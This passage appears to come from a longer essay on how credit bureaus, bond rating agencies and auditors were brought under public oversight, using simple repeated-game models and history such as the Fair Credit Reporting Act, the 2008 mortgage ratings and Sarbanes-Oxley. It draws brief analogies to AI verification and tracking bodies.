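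The lenders who paid for these reports still wanted them to be accurate, but some errors cost them much more than others. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. The lender should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a bad mark raises that chance to 10%, the lender will turn the applicant down, even though nine in ten such applicants would have paid. Hunt therefore expects credit files to include false bad marks more often than they omit true ones. A false bad mark can keep an applicant from getting a home or a car, while the lender may lose only $100 in profit.

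Applicants weren't the bureau's customers, so the bureau had little reason to consider their losses. Many merchants in Dun's books had been in a similar position, but a merchant could at least subscribe or send in a balance sheet. Consumers often didn't know that a file existed. Before 1970, some bureaus discouraged lenders from telling rejected applicants which bureau had supplied the report, or even that there had been one.

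False bad marks also weaken the incentive to be honest. In the simple game of repeated trade, let e be the chance in each round that a false report ends all later business for an honest trader. Honesty is now the better choice when

(p − e) × d/(1 − d(1 − e)) ≥ a − 1.

With d = 0.9, a = 3 and no false reports, p had to be at least 0.22. If e is 0.05, that minimum rises to 0.37, because the honest trader has less future business to protect and honesty no longer fully protects it. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since real errors rarely shut somebody out of all credit forever. Still, lenders as a group gain when bureaus fix false marks, but a single lender gets only a small share of that gain and has little reason to pay for the corrections.

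### The hearings of the 1960s

Congress came across the credit bureaus in 1966, while a committee was examining a plan for a database that would let federal agencies share statistics. According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, the hearings helped to kill the plan and revealed that private bureaus already had the public under surveillance. The bureaus were just starting to computerize. Los Angeles did so in 1965, and New York and San Francisco followed in 1967. That year the industry issued more than 97 million credit reports and had files on more than 110 million people.

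House and Senate committees held several more sets of hearings between 1968 and 1970. The industry favored self-regulation, and its trade association drew up voluntary privacy guidelines. The association's executive director said on a CBS News program that bureaus gave reports only to legitimate lenders and checked any lenders they didn't know.

CBS tested this for the same program, which it broadcast in March 1969. It invented a company with a rented mailbox, picked names at random from telephone books, and wrote to twenty bureaus saying that the company wanted to give these people credit. Ten bureaus mailed back reports without asking any questions. The test was small and covered only one of the bureaus' promises. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, calls the episode perhaps the most notorious incident in the controversy.

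A Senate committee listed seven problems with credit reporting. People couldn't find out that a report was hurting them, see what was in it, or easily get mistakes corrected. Bureaus didn't keep files confidential or update public records, and they collected personal gossip that had little to do with credit. An old failure could also follow someone permanently, however well they had behaved since.

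Senator William Proxmire led the effort to pass a credit reporting law. Shortly before Congress adjourned, the Senate attached his proposal to a bill about bank records and secret foreign accounts, and some House members resented the move. The Fair Credit Reporting Act became law on October 26, 1970, and took effect six months later.

### What the Act required and what the bureaus received

Under the Act, a store that refused to open an account for someone even partly because of a credit report had to tell the applicant so and give the bureau's name and address. The applicant could then visit the bureau, bring a companion, and hear the substance of everything in the file except medical records. The bureau also had to say who had received a report on the applicant in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for a job.

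If an applicant disputed an item, the bureau had to investigate and delete anything it found to be wrong or couldn't verify. An applicant who still disagreed could add a short statement to the file. Bureaus also had to drop most bad information after seven years and bankruptcies after fourteen, give reports only to people with a permitted reason to see them, and use reasonable procedures to make files as accurate as possible. Anyone harmed when a bureau negligently broke these rules could sue for damages and legal fees.

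In return, the Act barred consumers from using what they learned through it to sue the bureaus for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence under state law, unless a bureau had given out false information with malice or intent to injure them. Without this protection, opening the files would have given consumers the evidence for thousands of lawsuits.

Consumers gave up fairly little, since they had rarely won such cases. But some courts had begun to treat carelessness as a sign of malice, and the Act limited that trend. Under the Act, an error was not in itself a violation. Hunt notes that judges have weighed the benefit of greater accuracy against its cost when deciding whether a bureau's procedures were reasonable.

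The Act covered reports on consumers but not on businesses. Ullman points out that a merchant who was the subject of a false report still had to rely on the old common law. The Act would therefore not have protected the merchants in Tappan's original ledgers, even though it grew out of his invention.

### Stronger rights and federal inspectors

Congress strengthened the Act in 1996, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its main enforcer, then sued several bureaus for putting too little effort into handling disputes. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 gave everyone a free report each year from each national bureau, let people take a dispute straight to the lender that had supplied the information, and created fraud alerts for victims of identity theft. Lenders now had to notify people who got much worse terms than other customers because of a report, as well as those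 they refused.

The industry gained federal preemption, which meant federal rules displaced state laws on the same matters. A temporary ban on new state rules in several areas of credit reporting became permanent. Bureaus had argued that different rules in each state would split up their files and raise costs. Consumer groups were unhappy with the House version of the bill. Saunders, Mierzwinski and colleagues argued in *Fixing the Credit Reporting System* that this version offered no meaningful solution to the most important problems raised at the hearings.

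Before 2010, federal enforcement mostly meant suing a bureau after something went wrong. That year, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that can send examiners into the larger credit bureaus to inspect their records and procedures. It began doing so in 2012. The effect of this power depends on the agency's willingness to use it, and in April 2025 new leaders told staff to cut examinations by half. In 2026, three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, still hold the main files under the amended 1970 Act.

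### The accuracy study of 2012

The 2003 law also ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. In its largest study, which it sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 volunteers reviewed 2,968 of their own reports with help from researchers, according to CRM Buyer's *FTC Finds Consumer Credit Reports Rife With Errors*. If a report seemed to have an error that could affect the volunteer's credit, the researchers sent it to Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, for rescoring, and the volunteer disputed the error through the Act's dispute process. The FTC explains that the researchers then compared the new report and score with the originals.

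Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013) notes that about 26% of the volunteers found at least one error that might affect their score. About 20% had an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it, and 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms on a loan or insurance. Associated Press' *1 in 5 consumers had credit report error* (2013) used the 20% figure in its headline, while CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, quoted "just" five percent. Both figures are right, but the smaller one is the better measure of harm. In a country with around 200 million credit files, it would still mean 10 million people.

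The study probably missed some errors, because it counted only those that the bureau or lender agreed to correct. When the FTC followed up with people whose disputes had not been resolved in their favor, most still believed that at least one item was wrong, according to insideARM's *Follow-Up Study on Credit Report Accuracy*, though they could have been mistaken. People also have little reason to dispute errors that help them, such as a late payment left off the report. The study therefore can't show whether Hunt is right to expect that false bad marks are more common than missing true ones.

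The study also cannot show whether the Act made reports more accurate, because there was no similar study from before 1970. But it does show that serious errors were still common after four decades of regulation. The Act relies heavily on people checking their own files, and for a long time few did. In 1989 consumers asked to see about 2% of the reports that bureaus issued. An industry study from the early 1990s covered nearly 16,000 applicants whom lenders had turned down, and correcting a report reversed the decision for only 36 of them. That low number is weak evidence that errors rarely affected decisions, because relatively few of the applicants had asked for their reports.

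### Regulating the scorer instead of the scored

In this case, the state mainly took over one of the four functions of a private order, supervising whoever keeps the records. The Act places duties on credit bureaus and on the lenders that use or supply their files. It doesn't add a duty for borrowers to repay, which contract law already imposed, or require lenders to refuse people with bad records. Lenders can still overlook a bad report, charge more or turn the applicant away, so the punishment is still reputational and private companies still decide how severe it is.

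Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, most bad marks disappear from a person's credit report after seven years, whereas the record in Milgrom and colleagues' model is permanent. The limit somewhat weakens the penalty for default, but it also gives people who have defaulted a reason to rebuild their reputation.

A law that regulated AI trackers in the same way could make them correct their mistakes, but developers would be as free as before to break their pledges. By contrast, regulators gave bond rating agencies' opinions legal force decades before supervising the agencies closely.

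Lenders could also still choose whether to share information, and their interests didn't always match the bureaus'. In the late 1990s, lenders that together held half of all consumer credit stopped reporting credit limits or highest balances on at least some credit card accounts. Hunt suggests they may have been trying to keep competitors away from their best customers. A missing limit can make a borrower seem closer to maxing out a card, which lowers their score.

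Federal regulators warned that incomplete files could lead to bad lending decisions, and the bureaus announced that they would restrict access for lenders that withheld information. Several lenders then started sending more complete records. Nearly thirty years after Congress began regulating them, the bureaus were still using the traditional punishment of a private order, the threat to exclude members who break its rules. But this threat had limits. In 2003 the student-loan company Sallie Mae stopped sending repayment records to two of the three national bureaus, and no law required it to send them.

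## Bond ratings: private opinions written into public rules

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds by how likely the railroads were to repay them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Moody based his symbols on those that Dun and Bradstreet used for merchants. Investors paid for the book and were free to ignore its grades.

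Over the following decades, US regulators wrote ratings from Moody's and its competitors into rules on what banks, insurers, brokers and investment funds could own. Consumer credit bureaus never gained this kind of power. Congress did not put the rating agencies under formal supervision until 2006, the year before their ratings of mortgage securities began to collapse.

### Ratings before regulation

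Poor's followed Moody's into the business in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924 (White 2010, *The Credit Rating Agencies*). Poor's and Standard later merged into Standard & Poor's (S&P). All of them sold thick manuals to investors. The best-known scale today runs from AAA, the safest grade, through AA, A, BBB and BB, and ends at D for default. Bonds rated BBB- or above count as "investment grade", and those below are "speculative", or junk.

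The first ratings seem to have been useful without legal backing. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) studied how the bond market responded to Moody's 1909 book in *The Value of Ratings*. Although public information could explain most of the grades, investors started to demand a higher return on a bond when Moody gave it a lower grade than its price implied. Bonds in the book also became cheaper to trade, because the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices narrowed.

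Courts used the manuals before regulators did. Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding Rating Addiction*, searched American court reports from 1900 to 1940 and found that references to the agencies took off in the 1920s. Many of these cases were about trustees, who must invest other people's money as a prudent person would. In a 1918 case, a trustee testified that he knew Poor's and Moody's manuals were the best, but couldn't remember whether he had looked at them before or after buying some bonds. The judge decided that the trustees had not been prudent. In 1922 another judge found that bonds a trustee had bought at about 98 had been a proper investment, although they had since fallen to around 70. He cited their "A" rating from Moody's.

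Flandreau and Sławatyniec call this a "legal license". Judges asked whether the financial industry relied on a rating, not whether it was right, so a trustee who followed a bad rating was fairly safe from blame.

### How the ratings became rules

Bond prices were plunging in 1931, and many banks would have looked insolvent if they had valued their bonds at market prices. The Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated in the top four grades at cost but made them write down lower-rated bonds. Flandreau and Sławatyniec found the original instruction, which required bank examiners to note each bond's rating but didn't explain what a rating was, evidently because the examiners already knew.

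The rule of February 15, 1936 went much further by prohibiting banks from buying speculative bonds and referring them to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of the term. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 listed bonds failed the test (Partnoy 1999, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*). Bankers in Missouri protested that the government had never before handed such a judgment to private companies. In May the Comptroller said that bank directors were still responsible for their investments and couldn't rely on ratings alone. But bond dealers soon found that they could almost never sell a bank anything rated below BBB. The agencies had previously rated bonds only after they were on sale, but companies now had a reason to get a rating before issuing them.

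State insurance regulators later tied insurers' capital requirements to ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, did the same for brokers. A broker calculating its capital had to deduct a percentage of the value of each bond it held, and the percentage depended on the bond's rating.

The SEC worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone, so it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It immediately gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch this status, but never published formal criteria for obtaining it. It admitted four more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the total back to three by the end of 2000.

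Because of these rules, a downgrade had consequences that a bad report from Dun had never had. Under the insurance rules that Partnoy describes, an insurer with $100 million of bonds rated BBB- had to hold $1 million of capital against them. If the agencies cut the bonds by one step, to BB+, the requirement doubled to $2 million. At B it was $4.5 million, and at CCC it was $10 million. The requirement rose even if the borrower had never missed a payment. An insurer without spare capital would have to raise more or sell the bonds, and if several insurers sold at once, the price would fall for everyone else who held them.

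### The regulatory license

Partnoy, a law professor, argues that these rules changed what the agencies sold. At first they sold information, which was worth buying only because they had a reputation for accuracy. Once a good rating let a bank buy a bond, or let an insurer hold less capital, borrowers would pay for the rating even if nobody learned anything from it. Partnoy calls this legal benefit a "regulatory license".

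He illustrates the argument with a company that certifies meat. If shoppers use its label to choose good meat, the company loses business when it approves bad meat. If the government then requires all meat to carry a label from one of a few approved companies, sellers need a label whatever shoppers think of it. The company can now approve meat full of filler, as long as the government keeps it on the approved list.

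The simple game of repeated trade shows how large this effect could be. Let s be the share of a rating agency's future business that the law guarantees, whatever happens to the agency's reputation. Honest rating pays when

(1 − s) × p × d/(1 − d) ≥ a − 1.

In this example, a = 3 and a patient agency (d = 0.9) has an even chance of losing its unprotected business if it inflates a rating (p = 0.5). With no legal license, the agency would put 4.5 of future business at risk for a gain of 2. If the law guarantees half its business, it still risks 2.25 and stays honest. Once the guaranteed share, s, passes about 0.56, inflating ratings is profitable. A few rules that rely on ratings may therefore do no visible harm, but adding a few more can make it profitable to inflate them. The calculation assumes that regulators never withdraw their approval. If they withdrew it whenever they caught an agency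 cheating, the guaranteed share would shrink.

Partnoy's main evidence is that rating agencies became more important when regulators used their ratings more, in the 1930s and again after the mid-1970s, even though the agencies had just failed to anticipate large defaults. European companies, which faced fewer such rules, often went without a rating. Partnoy also cites Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive who told regulators in 1995 how an insurer could use an inflated rating to hold junk bonds cheaply. The borrower, the bank, the agency and the insurer all gained, and McGuire said "there is no one to be misled", since the insurer knew exactly what it was buying.

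The most concrete evidence is from money market funds, which many people use like bank accounts. From June 1991 the SEC barred these funds from keeping more than 5% of their assets in short-term company debt without the top rating. Their holdings of this second-tier debt fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million in December 1991. Second-tier companies paid 0.21 percentage points more interest than top-rated ones in June 1990 and 0.47 points more in February 1991. Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post, the Federal Reserve researchers who collected these figures, concluded that the rule had significantly reduced credit to such companies. But the funds' holdings had already dropped to $13.8 billion in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the limit. Several companies had recently defaulted, so the funds were probably becoming more cautious anyway.

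This evidence shows that a legal license was valuable, but not that having one made the agencies careless. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* makes a milder version of the argument, that protected agencies had no need to excel and settled for minimal competence.

### Reputation and the paying customer

In the early 1970s the agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds. White lists several possible reasons. Photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a manual without paying. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 made borrowers more eager to prove that they were safe, although it should have made investors more willing to pay as well. The agencies may also have realized that borrowers needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated buyers, which would fit Partnoy's account. Or the change may have been partly chance,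 since a business that serves two groups can charge either or both, as newspapers can with readers and advertisers.

An agency that depends on borrowers has a reason to please them. White also cites a model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp in which ratings come out too high even though every agency is honest. If three agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond one step too high or one step too low, at least one rating will be too high seven times in eight. A borrower who sees all three ratings before choosing which to pay for can then buy a high one.

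White nevertheless thinks that concern for their reputations kept the agencies in check for about thirty years. The agencies had thousands of customers, so no single borrower could do much damage by leaving. Most of these customers were companies and governments whose finances outsiders could check, so someone would soon have noticed a badly inflated rating. The usual complaint was that the agencies were too harsh. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, claiming that it had rated the district's bonds poorly because the district hadn't asked it for a rating. The courts dismissed the case.

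Default records also support the defenders. About 10% of bonds with Moody's top grade defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of those rated Ba, its equivalent of BB. Partnoy accepts that ratings track defaults, but argues that agencies often downgrade a borrower only after everyone knows it is in trouble. A downgrade can also raise the borrower's costs and make default more likely.

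The early history complicates both sides' arguments. Bernstein and colleagues show that ratings could attract buyers on their merits, which Partnoy doesn't dispute. Flandreau and Sławatyniec use court cases to show that the law was already protecting people who followed ratings before 1931, when investors still paid for them. On their account, making investors pay again would not remove the problem, because a trustee who wants protection from lawsuits may care little about accuracy. They also found that Moody's share price kept falling until 1933, despite the Comptroller's 1931 rule, though they think this counts only against the simplest version of the license argument.

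### The mortgage ratings of 2007 and 2008

By the early 2000s, the agencies' most profitable work had shifted from rating ordinary bonds to rating securities built from home loans. Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold residential mortgage-backed securities, which were claims on the loan payments. They divided the claims into layers, so that the lowest layer took the first losses and the top one could get an AAA rating. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) repackaged pieces of these securities and divided them into layers again.

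Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In April 2010 Senator Carl Levin told a Senate subcommittee that the three main rating agencies' annual revenue had risen from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from rating complex products like these.

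The subcommittee published its findings in 2011 as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. House prices stopped rising in 2006, and more borrowers began to default. In July 2007 the two agencies downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on such products to junk.

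The subcommittee thought the mass downgrades had caused the market for these securities to collapse, partly because holders sold assets that had lost their investment grade. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reported S&P's reply that its downgrades reflected the collapse in credit and hadn't caused it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the mortgages were failing and rules based on ratings also gave many holders a reason to sell at the same time.

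The subcommittee blamed the bad ratings on competition for market share, pressure from investment banks, poor models, too few staff, and federal rules that created demand for top grades. Regulators had also relied on the ratings. According to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that many regulators had assumed AAA securities would always be easy to sell, and that this reliance "was mistaken".

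Partnoy warned in 1999 that legal privileges would encourage inaccurate ratings, and the crisis made him look right. But the same privileges had covered ordinary bonds for decades, apparently without failures on this scale, so they can't be the whole explanation. The conditions that White credits with protecting ordinary ratings were much weaker for mortgage securities. Outsiders couldn't easily check a pool of thousands of loans, which made inflated ratings harder to spot and lowered p. An investment bank that brought one deal after another was a far more valuable customer than a school district, which raised a. The legal privileges made these problems worse by guaranteeing demand for the product.

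### The reforms of 2006 and 2010

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 gave the SEC power to register and inspect rating agencies, and it finally set out how a new agency could qualify. But it barred the SEC from regulating their rating methods. The SEC's first rules under the Act took effect in June 2007, only weeks before the mass downgrades, so the Act had little chance to prevent them.

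The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened supervision of the agencies and made it easier for investors to sue them. An investor no longer had to show as much about an agency's state of mind to get a case past its first stage. Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform* found that this change had little effect.

Congress also tried to revoke the regulatory license. It deleted ratings from several federal statutes, and Section 939A of the Act required every federal agency to remove them from its rules and choose another standard of creditworthiness. The Comptroller's office, which had started the use of ratings in regulation in 1931, proposed a new test of credit quality and guidance on how banks should show that their bonds met it, as Orrick's *Section 939A* describes. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from the brokers' capital rules almost forty years after adding them.

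*Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) reports that regulators had trouble finding a substitute for ratings that everyone would accept. Partnoy had recommended credit spreads, the extra return that investors demand on a risky bond. Spreads respond to news faster than ratings do, but they also jump during panics, and the Comptroller had turned to ratings in 1931 to spare banks from panic prices.

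Removing ratings from the rules doesn't stop investors from using them. A pension fund, for example, can still promise its members that it will buy only investment-grade bonds. Mollengarden argues that Congress identified investors' excessive trust in ratings as the problem but then addressed a different one. Section 939A also applies only to federal agencies, so it didn't change the states' insurance rules.

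The best evidence on accuracy comes from Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (2015), which compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no sign that they had become more accurate or informative. After the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that didn't default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades than before. According to the CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), the effect was strongest in industries where Fitch was weak and where Moody's and S&P had the most reason to protect their reputations.

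This suggests that reputation still influenced the agencies, but not necessarily in a useful way. After a scandal over inflated ratings, the safest course for an agency was to be too harsh, and borrowers paid for its mistakes through higher interest. The study covered only corporate bonds, so it can't show whether the reforms improved ratings of mortgage securities, which were the ones that had failed.

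The government relied on rating agencies for seventy years before it supervised them. The 1936 rule made a low rating a legal barrier, but regulators didn't inspect how the agencies produced their ratings or penalize them for mistakes. Regulators counted on the agencies' concern for their reputations to keep ratings accurate, but weakened that incentive by guaranteeing them customers who needed a rating whether or not they trusted it. A private AI verifier could also have less incentive to be accurate if its approval carried legal benefits.

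Ratings also proved much easier to write into rules than to remove. In a single 1936 ruling, the Comptroller barred banks from buying half of the country's listed bonds. The SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023) took ratings out of a rule against market manipulation thirteen years after Congress had ordered the change. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, explained that the replacement standard would rely on credit risk models.

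## Auditing: from peer review to a public overseer

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, must check them. Investors depend on this check because they can't inspect the books themselves, but the company pays the auditor. For most of the twentieth century the American accounting profession policed itself, and from the late 1970s audit firms reviewed one another's work. In 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors.

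The state took over more in auditing than in credit reporting or bond rating. The Board writes the auditing rules, inspects audit firms and can punish them, although private firms still do the audits.

### What an auditor promises

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances, in all material respects, under accepted accounting rules. An error is material if it is large enough to affect an investor's decision. The auditor's staff test a sample of invoices, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, count some of the stock in the warehouse, and look at the company's own controls, such as a rule that nobody can both approve a payment and make it. They don't check every transaction. If the auditor seriously doubts that the company can survive another year, the audit report must include a warning, known as a going-concern opinion.

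An auditor who issues a clean opinion promises to have searched competently for errors, but a clever fraud can still get past an honest auditor. This makes auditors hard to judge. Investors often find out that an audit was bad only after the company fails, and even then they may struggle to tell whether the auditor did poor work or was unlucky.

The traditional reason for trusting auditors is that a large firm that approves false accounts for one client risks its reputation with all the others. In a version of the simple game, suppose a firm earns a total of 1 per round from its clients. A client that pays a share k of this income threatens to leave unless the firm approves false accounts.

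If the firm refuses, it earns 1 − k in every round, which is worth (1 − k)/(1 − d). If it gives in, it earns 1 now and keeps all its later business, unless the fraud comes out and ruins it, which happens with probability p. Giving in is then worth 1 + (1 − p) × d/(1 − d). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − d shows that refusing is the better choice when

k ≤ p × d.

If d = 0.9 and one fraud in ten comes out (p = 0.1), the firm should refuse any client that pays less than 9% of its fees. A very large firm is unlikely to have a client bigger than that. But the partner in charge of an audit makes many of the decisions, and one client may account for half of that partner's income. That partner should refuse the client only if p is at least 0.56.

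This calculation also assumes that a strict auditor loses only one client. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019) argues that managers who receive much of their pay in company shares may see the auditor as an obstacle and prefer a compliant one. According to the post, this compromises auditors much more than the hope of selling consulting services does. If many managers prefer compliant auditors, a reputation for strictness costs an audit firm more than k. Investors may value strictness, but they usually don't choose the auditor.

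### The profession in charge

After the 1929 stock market crash, Congress considered how to make companies' accounts more reliable. In 1933 the accountant Arthur Carter told a Senate hearing that his profession audited companies' financial officers. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold new shares or bonds to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent private accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC, which extended the requirement to listed companies' annual reports. Like the later rules on bond ratings, these laws guaranteed demand for a private judgment whether or not investors trusted it.

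The SEC had the power to set accounting rules, but from 1938 it largely left this to the accounting profession. Accountants also wrote the standards for audits, and sometimes tightened them after a scandal. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, and much of the invented amount was inventory. Auditors didn't have to inspect a client's inventory then, but within a year the profession changed its standards to require it.

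The scandals of the 1970s were harder to contain. The insurer Equity Funding had invented thousands of policies, and hundreds of companies admitted to bribes and other questionable payments, many of them hidden in the accounts. In a study released in early 1977, Senate staff complained that the eight largest audit firms dominated the profession's rule-making. They recommended that the federal government set the standards itself.

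Later that year the profession's national association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), created a section for firms that audited public companies. Members had to undergo peer review, and a new Public Oversight Board monitored the program. In June 1978 a bill in Congress proposed a regulator for audit firms. In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) note that this regulator closely resembled the PCAOB, and they cite a history that treats self-regulation as the profession's reaction to the threat of such a law.

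Forestalling means adopting voluntary rules to make legislation less likely or weaker. The bill failed, and the profession kept control for another 24 years. Peer review gave legislators a reason to wait, but nobody can prove that it stopped the bill, since most bills fail.

### How a peer review worked

Every three years, a member firm chose a reviewer, usually another audit firm, and paid for the review. The reviewer read the member firm's manuals and checklists, interviewed its staff, and examined the working papers from a sample of its audits. The reviewer then gave one of three opinions, which the public could read.

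The reviewers' opinion depended on how bad the problems were. If they saw more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards, they listed a "significant" weakness but still gave an unmodified opinion, which was a pass. If they found evidence that the firm had broken the standards, they listed a "serious" weakness and gave a modified opinion. In the worst cases, they gave an adverse opinion.

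The AICPA's section could order a firm to train its staff or undergo another review early, and it could expel a firm that refused. Critics complained that it rarely punished anyone. The Public Oversight Board could investigate and recommend changes, but it had no disciplinary powers and relied on the profession for money. According to Lennox and Pittman, the AICPA withdrew the board's funding after a dispute over how much authority the board had.

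Lennox and Pittman collected 1,982 peer review reports from 1997 to 2007. About 97% were passes, with only 54 modified opinions and 10 adverse ones. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) switched reviewers for their next review, compared with 32% of firms that had passed.

Even so, the reports contained useful information. In the year after a modified or adverse opinion, 27% of firms had a net loss of clients and only 6% had a net gain. Among firms with a spotless report, 8% had a net loss and 17% had a net gain. These figures exclude clients that the audit firm dropped. Lennox and Pittman cite a separate study that used private data from a company that insured auditors and linked bad peer reviews to overworked staff and risky clients.

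Peer review therefore did some of what a reputation system should do. It identified some weak firms, and clients left them. But the sample was mostly small firms, and an opinion that 97% of firms receive is little help in telling which of those firms are better.

### Enron, Andersen and Deloitte

Enron reported a large loss in October 2001, admitted in November that it had overstated several years of profits, and filed for bankruptcy on December 2. It had used partnerships run by its own executives to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

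That same December, Deloitte & Touche, another of the five, gave Andersen a clean peer review. Andersen admitted soon afterward that its staff had shredded documents about Enron. Lennox and Pittman cite the accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Jere Francis, who thought the review helped end self-regulation. A system that could pass Andersen that month was very hard to defend to Congress. Still, one disastrous audit didn't necessarily make Deloitte's opinion wrong, because a peer review judged a whole firm from a sample of its audits.

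Andersen collected about $52 million from Enron in 2000, out of roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue. By the calculation above, a patient firm would refuse to approve false accounts for such a client if there was even a 1 in 150 chance that the fraud would come out and ruin the firm. But the Houston partners who ran the audit had much more to gain from keeping the client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained.

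Andersen's reputation did suffer for this. Clients began leaving in early 2002. Federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March, a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Many clients left after the charges, so the damage from lost trust can't be separated from the damage done by the state. Either way, the risk of losing the whole firm had not made the Houston partners say no.

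### From Enron to Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress had several proposals for a new overseer within months of Enron's bankruptcy. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, suggested a private body with more outsiders on it. The Public Oversight Board, which Pitt had not consulted, voted to dissolve itself in protest.

Representative Michael Oxley introduced a bill in February that required an overseer but left many of the details to the SEC. The House passed it on April 24 by 334 votes to 90. In the Senate, Paul Sarbanes proposed a stronger board, with its powers set out in the law itself. The banking committee, which he chaired, held ten hearings in February and March. The accounting profession lobbied against the bill, and the committee's vote slipped from May to June 18, when it approved the bill by 17 votes to 4.

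A week later WorldCom, which Andersen had also audited, announced that it had hidden $3.8 billion of ordinary costs by recording them as long-term investments. This let it spread the costs over many years and report profits when it was losing money.

The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 on July 15. House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a text close to the Senate's, and on July 25 it passed the House 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

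WorldCom reduced the number of legislators willing to vote against a public overseer. The idea was already in the committee's bill and had appeared in a different form in 1978. After Enron alone, Congress might well have passed something closer to the House bill, or the Senate might have let the matter drop as stock prices and news coverage returned to normal.

The law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known criticism of this process in a 2005 article. Romano argued that Congress had passed several rules on corporate governance in a panic, without considering research that suggested they would do little good. The rules required audit committees of independent directors, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, banned most company loans to executives, and made chief executives certify the accounts. Romano said advocates had promoted some of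 these ideas for years and used the crisis to get them passed. Romano wanted companies to choose whether to adopt the rules.

This criticism is weaker when applied to the PCAOB, which wasn't one of Romano's main targets. The weaknesses of peer review had long been public, and the Senate committee had held its hearings and voted before WorldCom's announcement. But Romano's general point still applies. A nearly unanimous vote within weeks of a scandal shows that opposing the law had become politically risky, but it is very little evidence of whether the law was well designed.

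### The Board's powers

Any firm, US or foreign, that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB. The Board writes the standards for these audits. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. It can demand documents and testimony, fine firms and individuals, and suspend or bar them from auditing public companies. The original Act allowed fines of up to $15 million for a firm's most serious violations.

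The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and its staff are not government employees. But the SEC appoints its board members and must approve its budget and rules. Public companies pay for it through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so the profession can't cut off its funding as the AICPA did with the old board. Its inspectors can't work for an audit firm at the same time, and the firms have no say in which inspectors they get.

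Congress left some private arrangements in place. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, still writes the accounting rules that companies follow, but not the rules for auditing them. Companies still pay their own auditors, although the audit committee, rather than management, now hires them.

The Act also kept part of the inspectors' findings secret. A public inspection report lists serious problems in individual audits without naming the clients. Criticism of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff or decides which clients to accept, stays private if the firm fixes the problem within twelve months. This gives firms a strong reason to cooperate, but it keeps clients and investors from learning which firms have the worst quality controls.

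### Did public inspection work better?

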